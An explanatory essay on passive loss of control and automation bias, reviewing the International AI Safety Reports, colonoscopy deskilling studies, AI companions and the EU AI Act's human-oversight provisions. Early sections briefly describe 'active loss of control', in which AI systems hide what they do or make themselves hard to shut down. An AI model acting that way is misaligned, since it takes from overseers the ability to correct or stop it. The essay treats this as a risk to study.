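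Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. More than 100 people contributed to the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The experts, not the governments, had the final say over the content of both editions.

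The report is about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The writers sort its risks into three classes:

- malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm, for example through fraud or cyberattacks;
- malfunctions, in which AI causes harm that its users did not intend;
- systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society.

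The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines its third class of risks, systemic risks, as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". It notes that the EU AI Act uses the term differently, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Passive loss of control in the 2025 edition

The 2025 International AI Safety Report placed the harm under malfunctions, in the section on loss of control. The term covered scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report distinguished two kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, perhaps by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves difficult to shut down, whereas passive loss of control involves no such behaviour.

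The 2025 International AI Safety Report described two ways passive loss of control could happen. An AI system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. Or people could check the decisions but don't, because they strongly trust the system and nobody requires them to. The report based this concern partly on research into automation bias. It added that competition may push companies or governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, which is close to the process that Hendrycks and Mazeika expected to produce enfeeblement.

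The International AI Safety Report covered passive loss of control in one paragraph and part of a chart. The rest of the section was about active loss of control, which researchers discuss more often. The report acknowledged that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", and that researchers had described only "in broad strokes" how either kind could lead to catastrophe.

The 2025 edition classed passive loss of control as a malfunction, which is odd, since people may stop overseeing a system precisely because it works well. The report also covered related problems in other sections. Under reliability, it said that discouraging overreliance would require better AI literacy among users. Under labour, it warned that more capable AI would probably increase the risks to workers' autonomy from software that assigns tasks and monitors productivity. Under market concentration,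 it noted that if hospitals and banks all depend on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt many services at once.

### What moved in 2026, and what disappeared

| Topic | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive loss of control | A paragraph and part of a chart in the loss-of-control section | A footnote in the same section |
| Automation bias | Part of the case for passive loss of control | Evidence of harm to individual autonomy |
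| Competitive pressure | A reason to delegate too much to AI | A reason to adopt AI too quickly or cut safeguards |
| Decisions too opaque or fast to oversee | A route to passive loss of control | In neither the loss-of-control section nor the autonomy section |
| Software that directs and monitors workers | In the labour section | In neither the labour section nor the autonomy section |
| Many sectors depending on a few AI systems | In a section on market concentration | No section of its own |

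In the 2026 footnote, Bengio and colleagues define passive loss of control as broad adoption of AI that undermines human control through over-reliance. They refer readers to the autonomy section for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. That section carries over the point about the psychology of trusting machines too much, but not the one about speed and opacity. The latter doesn't depend on psychology, since a regulator with no misplaced trust could still be unable to follow a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

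Autonomy gained its own section in 2026, while the class of systemic risks shrank from six sections to two. The 2025 sections covered labour, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Only labour kept its section in that class, alongside the new one on autonomy. This suggests that autonomy had come to be seen as more important, or at least that there was now enough research to fill a section. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has since included autonomy, alongside cultural flourishing and child safety, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

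The new arrangement no longer treats well-functioning AI as a malfunction, but it separates passive loss of control from the report's most serious warning. The 2026 report lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity to use them, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. A system that people merely trust too much has no such propensity, so passive loss of control cannot meet the second condition. The warning that some experts take human extinction seriously therefore applies only to active loss of control.

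Other researchers have kept active and passive loss of control together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explicitly includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, also treats the two as forms of one problem.

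The 2026 edition contains one link between dependence and active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that as people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons, but say it is very uncertain how common such motives are. In that case, a harm to individual users could contribute to the much larger harm of losing control of AI systems.

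### Weaker skills and the colonoscopy study

The autonomy section begins by defining autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Autonomy requires authenticity, meaning that the values really are one's own, and agency, meaning the ability, opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. This dependence explains why losing a skill should count as a harm to autonomy, a point DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy left unexplained. For example, a patient who can no longer follow an argument about two treatments can still choose one, but the choice is less their own.

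Bengio and colleagues accept that cognitive offloading can save effort and make people more efficient. Their main evidence that it can also erode skill comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors used it on some days and not on others.

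The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a drop of "6%", which understates the relative fall of about a fifth.

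The cause of the fall is much less certain than the fall itself. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues name this increase in workload as a possible confounder. They adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were rushing.

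Two other results are reasons for caution. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant. A heavier workload or a change in patients could lower detection rates both with and without AI. The fall in detection without AI was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. On these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

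It isn't clear that these doctors lost a skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They also argue that the doctors' abilities are unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. This is reasonable, but it also counts against deskilling. A lapse in attention seems more likely, perhaps because the doctors had come to expect the software's help and kept expecting it when the software was off.

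A later trial in Norway supports this reading, though not decisively. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the Polish one, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable.

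| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. That would be good news about doctors' skill, but it would be less reassuring for a hospital whose software suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

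The Norwegian result is also less precise than it looks. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but that study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

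*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established remedy.

The software in both studies only looks for polyps, so the best-known evidence in a report on general-purpose AI comes from a narrow tool. That evidence could understate the loss of skill from chatbots, which affect many more skills than a polyp detector does. It could also overstate the loss, because people use chatbots less uniformly, and using one for a single task won't weaken unrelated skills.

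For general-purpose skills, the International AI Safety Report cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a critical-thinking questionnaire. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for at least part of the link. But the participants assessed themselves, and the link may also arise because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. The report describes research in this area as being at an early stage and calls for further studies.

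### Automation bias when correcting a mistake takes effort

The evidence on automation bias is older and firmer. Before modern AI existed, studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people missed problems an automated system failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues report similar behaviour with AI in medical diagnosis and other decisions.

The main example in the 2026 edition is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Researchers can assign an extra step at random but not an existing attitude, so the finding about attitudes is presumably a correlation. The report gives no effect sizes for either finding.

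The finding about effort may not reflect misplaced trust, since a participant may have noticed the mistake and decided that fixing it wasn't worth the trouble. In that case, improving people's understanding of AI would do little, while making corrections easier might help a lot. The experiment also doesn't show whether the habit lasts, and Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

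In another study the report cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the chatbot's opinions, both in the text and in their own views. This shift is harder to recognise as an error, since there may be no correct opinion to compare it with. It is probably the section's clearest example of a threat to authenticity as the report defines it.

Possible remedies include holding people more accountable for decisions, making them think slowly before they accept a suggestion, and running "reliance drills" in which organisations check whether employees depend on AI too much. However, Bengio and colleagues note that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them work unaided removes some of the reason for using it.

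### AI companions and emotional dependence

AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often as a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of active users. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under risks to human autonomy because dependence on a companion could weaken a person's self-control or narrow their social life, but also note that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy.

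The report cites a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment, fun and curiosity about chatbots. Passing time and reducing stress came next, followed by companionship. The survey gives some idea of what users want from companions, but it cannot show how many are dependent, and it leaves out anyone who tried a companion and stopped using it.

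Studies of AI companions have had mixed results. Some found that heavy users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less socially active. Others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Differences among users may explain much of this. Bengio and colleagues mention evidence that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, which would produce a link between heavy use and loneliness even if companions did no harm.

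The only figures on how common the problem is come from OpenAI and cover ChatGPT, which is not a companion app. In a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. About 0.07% of users showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at 490,000 people. On the same user count, 0.15% would be about a million people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the crises, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. "Heightened attachment" is also a weaker condition than emotional dependence, which they define as including intense craving, submission and self-deception.

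Outside researchers cannot easily check these estimates because companies give them little access to real conversations. The companies with the best evidence about dependence also profit from frequent use.

### Severity, read from the wording

The writers of both editions describe risks one by one and do not rank them. Their purpose is to summarise the evidence, and the 2025 writers said openly that they disagreed among themselves on major questions, so a ranking might have been hard to agree on. The closest substitute is the wording. For the harms in the autonomy section it runs roughly like this:

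| Harm | How the 2026 writers describe the evidence |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | It "persists with new AI tools", and evidence has accumulated |
| Weaker critical thinking | Research is "nascent" |
| Psychological effects of companions | Evidence is "early-stage and mixed" |
| Society-wide effects of lost autonomy | Possibilities are "highly speculative" |

These phrases express confidence, not severity, and the two rank the harms in nearly opposite order. Confidence is highest for the smallest harm, an uncorrected label in an experiment, and lowest for the largest. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because researchers can run an experiment on 2,784 people but not on a civilization.

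The International AI Safety Report describes the severity of loss of control without firm evidence. It calls the scenarios hypothesised and says that experts disagree about whether they could happen, but still concludes that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The autonomy section has no equivalent statement, although the result might be just as permanent as an AI system seizing control if people handed over enough important decisions and could not take them back.

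One defence of the difference is that active loss of control has a long literature, with proposed capabilities that researchers can test for, while hardly anyone has worked out how passive loss would unfold. A synthesis can only summarise research that exists. But then "highly speculative" describes the state of research as much as the risk. Both editions warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act wrongly if they act early, or too late if they wait. They apply it to AI in general, but it is especially awkward for a harm that people notice only after years of dependence.

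### Whether "systemic" means society-wide

Under the 2025 definition, a risk can be systemic because it results from widespread deployment, whether the harm falls on society as a whole or on many people separately. Harm to autonomy mostly falls on people separately. Bengio and colleagues introduce the section as a discussion of individual autonomy, and their evidence concerns individual doctors, experimental participants and chatbot users. The estimate of 490,000 people in crisis is a count of individual cases. If the number of users doubled, the count would double, but the kind of harm would be the same.

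Market concentration, which had its own section in the 2025 report, creates risk by connecting organisations that use the same AI system. If many hospitals use one system, a fault can hit all of them on the same day, and none can send its patients to the others. A million people who each trust a chatbot slightly too much are not connected in this way unless something else links them, such as the institutions that rely on their judgement.

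The 2026 report considers such links in four sentences near the end of the section. Some researchers argue that people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which could gradually make institutions less accountable. Losses of individual autonomy might also build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society more broadly. The report calls these ideas highly speculative and adds that there are no methods to detect or measure such effects. The rest of the section is mostly about individuals, although its title presents the risks as systemic.

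The neighbouring section on labour may contain some of the best evidence about a society-wide loss of skill. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. But several studies found that since late 2022, employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while holding steady or growing among older workers in the same occupations. One study found that British firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. If this continues, a profession could lose its skills as its older workers retire. Bengio and colleagues discuss these findings in terms of jobs and wages, and do not connect them to autonomy.

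## The EU AI Act's automation-bias provision: a duty to keep human overseers aware

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much, a tendency called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The duty covers only how an overseer treats a system's output, and lawmakers have postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

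### Which systems the duty covers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body, as some medical devices do. It can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan or identifying people remotely by their faces. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

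A driver who follows a navigation device past a "no entry" sign probably falls outside the provision. People who use AI purely for personal purposes have no duties as deployers, according to a marked-up copy of the amended law by the firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The device may not count as high-risk either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, clarifies that a system meant solely for convenience or user assistance has no safety function.

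### What providers must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

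Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
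- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Suppose a credit-scoring system recommends that a bank refuse a loan. The provider must have designed the system so that the loan officer can find out what the score does and doesn't measure, knows how tempting it is to accept the score without question, and can approve the loan anyway. Point (b) does not require the officer to catch any mistakes.

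The Act describes automation bias as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier call this definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that prescribes a specific procedure against human error. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

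A second check also helps less than it seems to if both people trust the system too much. Checking separately keeps the second person from copying the first, but both can still defer to the system. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person accepts one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only one false match in 25. If they make the same mistakes for the same reason, they will still both accept one in five.

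### What deployers must do, and what is left of Article 4

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers, such as a company that buys software to sort job applications. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

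Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A company could therefore give one recruiter 50 applications a day and another 500, although the second would have much less time to disagree with the software. The Act sets no limit, but an authority could still argue that the second recruiter lacked the "necessary support".

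Article 4, on AI literacy, is the broadest provision in the Act that bears on overreliance, because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition, which includes the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and awareness of the harm it can cause. Someone who understands how often a chatbot is wrong should be less likely to over-rely on it.

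The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of literacy, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly small ones. A company that holds a course has now probably met its obligation, even if it finds that half the staff still trust the software blindly.

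### When the duties apply, and the fines

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
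| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers and monitor use | The same dates as Article 14 |

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce them.

Older systems are generally exempt from Article 14 unless their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the article's requirements. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption is awkward for automation bias because a provider can keep selling an interface that encourages people to click "accept", but would lose the exemption by significantly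 improving the design.

The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to some Annex I products where other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The same limits apply to deployers that breach Article 26.

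### One overseer and one decision

Article 14 addresses a specific harm, in which an overseer trusts a system too much, accepts a wrong output, and somebody else suffers. A patient might receive the wrong treatment, or an applicant might be refused a job they should have had. Automation bias matters here because it makes the overseer fail as a safeguard.

If an overseer's own skills decline but the software works well throughout, the provider has probably breached nothing. For example, a doctor might use diagnostic software for ten years and become worse at making diagnoses without it. Some researchers suspect that the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study lost skill in this way. A lawyer might try to present the lost skill as a violation of the doctor's fundamental rights, but this would be difficult if the doctor used the software willingly.

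While the law was in preparation, the European Parliament warned in an opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people who trust AI more than their own judgement "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The Act's final recitals, which explain its purposes, don't include this warning. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already contained the provision on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers singled out that bias.

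Two provisions still give deployers some reason to care about deskilling. Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary competence", so a hospital whose doctors could no longer recognise a bad recommendation might be in breach. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system, which has little practical value if nobody can do the work without it. But both provisions treat skill as a means of protecting other people. Neither requires deployers to measure their staff's unaided performance or give them time to practise.

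The Act allows national governments to adopt laws that protect workers' rights more strongly when employers use AI. A country could, for example, give doctors a right to regular practice without it.

The Act's oversight provisions don't address enfeeblement. Every bank in a country could comply with Articles 14 and 26 while hiring fewer and fewer people who had ever assessed a loan themselves. Each bank would need enough competent overseers for its own systems, but none would have to consider how many were left in the country as a whole. The Act deals with large-scale risks in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

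### Severity as a legal tier

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. It bans practices that pose unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system's level depends mainly on what it is for, so the Act bases severity on the possible consequences of a use and does not rate automation bias itself.

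This makes some sense, because blind trust in an exam-scoring system can do more damage than blind trust in a playlist recommender. But the legal tier doesn't reflect how often people over-rely on a system or how many do. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system isn't classified as high-risk for having a design that is especially likely to induce automation bias. A low-risk system wouldn't move to a higher tier just because it led millions of people to stop checking its answers.

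A provider may decide that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk and therefore isn't high-risk. One ground for this is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewer may over-rely on the system anyway. The exemption assumes that human review works. Once a provider claims it, the provision on automation bias no longer applies, even though that provision exists because human review may fail.

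The provider makes this assessment itself and must document its reasons. Authorities can ask to see them but don't have to approve them before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against the automation-bias provision before claiming the exemption.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission says in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use.

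### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight works as the Act assumes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) studied how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw AI systems that support hiring and lending decisions. Participants received recommendations either from an AI programmed to be fair or from a "generic" one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops to learn more about how participants had made their choices.

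Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and that their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team that ran the study, reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but did not eliminate it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

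This isn't a simple case of overreliance. If each decision was a choice between two people, somebody who never looked at the recommendations would agree with them about half the time, so a 55% agreement rate would suggest they had very little influence. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests that people were selective, tending to endorse recommendations that fitted views they already held.

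The participants' main failure was that they did not distinguish good advice from bad. They followed both the discriminatory AI and the fair one 55% of the time, which was too often for the first and arguably not often enough for the second. A warning about automation bias might have made people more sceptical of both, which would have reduced the benefit of the fair system as well as the harm from the discriminatory one. The warning would have done nothing about the participants' own prejudices, which the provision doesn't mention.

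The experiment compared two kinds of AI, not overseers with and without a warning, so it can't show whether awareness helps. Discrimination is also unusually hard to spot. A banker who sees one refusal at a time may find each one reasonable, and the pattern becomes visible only across many applicants. Overseers might be much better at catching an obviously dangerous drug dose. Still, the result is discouraging for hiring and lending, which the Act lists as high-risk uses.

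### Who causes the bias, and who has to deal with it

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty to providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. Providers design the system and its interface and write the instructions. But research also links automation bias to workload, task difficulty, training, the social environment and whether people are accountable for the outcome, and these are mostly up to the deployer. Tiredness and conscientiousness matter too, and providers have little influence over them.

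Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which makes the producer responsible for the product. This works well for household appliances, but automation bias occurs in the deployer's office, often long after the sale. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read to impose a similar duty on deployers, although its text does not state one, because overseers can hardly have the necessary training if nobody has told them about the bias.

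Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that a provider might treat point (b) as a duty to notify and do no more than add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider has to find out whether its measures make overseers aware of the bias.

They also think "awareness" is too narrow a remedy. Reducing an overseer's workload could make automation bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. The data-labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is consistent with this, since the effort involved affected how often people corrected mistakes.

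### Proving that an overseer was unaware

Awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove in court. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias itself could serve as evidence that a provider or deployer failed to make people aware, but the bias would then also need to be proved.

A single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. A recruiter who accepts a poor recommendation may have trusted the software too much, been in a hurry, or independently preferred the same candidate. Psychologists usually establish a bias by observing many decisions under controlled conditions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating those conditions after the event would cost too much. They think expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions. In a hypothetical case, if someone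 had approved 300 recommendations at four seconds each, the expert could treat that speed as some evidence of bias.

A court may also have no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with, which makes it hard to prove that automation bias led the overseer to a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and four of the men and three of the women receive interviews. The provider's own rule is that the rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. Here it is 75% (0.30 ÷ 0.40), so the shortlist fails. But interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that the process had been fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, so the overseer might be right to ignore the provider's rule.

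EU data-protection law takes a different approach by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that scoring can count as an automated decision if the lender's decision rests decisively on the score, even though a person formally makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, with overseers who are fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law. The data-protection approach addresses the machine's actual influence, which is closer to the real problem than overseers' awareness, though outsiders would find that influence nearly as hard to prove.

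### The case for asking only for awareness

One reason to keep the provision modest is that the causes of automation bias in high-risk uses, and the remedies for it, are uncertain, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Nobody knows exactly how the two interact. Providers might be unable to comply with a law that required them to eliminate automation bias, and if the law required specific measures, those could be wrong for many of the systems it covered.

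A stricter duty might also backfire. To protect themselves, providers could design systems that constantly express doubt, and overseers would then reject good advice along with bad. This would harm deployers and people who lost a loan or a job because an overseer had overruled a correct recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately, preferring human mistakes to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. If so, the provision protects human agency to some extent, although its text mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights.

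Focusing on providers also has a practical advantage. One provider may supply hundreds of deployers, so a better screen design reaches all of them, while a duty on deployers would depend on hundreds of separate training programmes. This is a good reason to give providers a duty, but not to leave deployers without one.

The effect of the weak wording depends on how courts read the rest of Article 14. If they hold providers to the word "effectively" in the first paragraph, a provider whose overseers accept nearly every wrong output would struggle to show compliance, whatever its manual said about automation bias. If they read the article as a list of features to include, a warning and a stop button might be enough.

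### Planted errors, a draft standard and guidelines still to come

The most concrete suggestions so far come from a non-binding guideline on human oversight by Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), last revised on 10 December 2025. For automation bias, it recommends training and a "forced error" mode that tests whether users apply their own judgement or simply trust the system. It also recommends assessing people after training to check that they have learned something.

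A forced-error mode could solve part of the problem of proof. Suppose a system that recommends welfare payments deliberately makes 20 mistakes in 400 recommendations, and an official accepts 14 of the mistakes. That is far better evidence of automation bias than one bad decision, and the provider has it before any lawsuit. Repeating the test every year might also give an early sign of deskilling, although a falling score could equally mean that the official was bored.

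Planted errors must be handled carefully, however. One of AESIA's standard examples is a smart insulin pump, and a deliberately wrong dose must never reach a patient. A test that counted only missed errors would reward people who rejected every recommendation, so it would also have to count the correct recommendations they rejected. AESIA's two measures for automation bias do not include a lighter workload or more time per decision.

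European standards will probably matter more than any national guideline. AESIA refers to a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission explains that once a harmonised standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume its system meets the corresponding requirements. If a warning in the manual is enough to meet the standard on oversight, most overseers may receive only that.

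This is why Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and ideally on human-AI interaction more broadly. Providers, and preferably deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence instead of following a list that could soon be out of date. The most rigorous approach would be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They concede that industry may have too much influence over how standards are written.

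They chose this route partly because they thought the Act itself was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU did amend it a year later, but left the wording on automation bias unchanged.

Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and then a second deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026, the EU had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

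The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 address which systems are high-risk, and further guidelines are to explain the resulting obligations, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. The Digital Omnibus requires this guidance to cover both Article 14 and Article 26, so the Commission could use it to say whether deployers, too, must make their overseers aware of automation bias.

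## Whether the EU's systemic-risk rules reach the harm

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and these rules cover harm to society as a whole. A society-wide loss of skill could arguably meet the Act's definition of "systemic risk". But the code of practice that explains how to comply doesn't list it among the risks every provider must assess, so providers would assess it only if they added it themselves.

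### Which companies have the duties

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025, the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties.

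Article 55, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, requires these providers to:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it fail;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track and report serious incidents;
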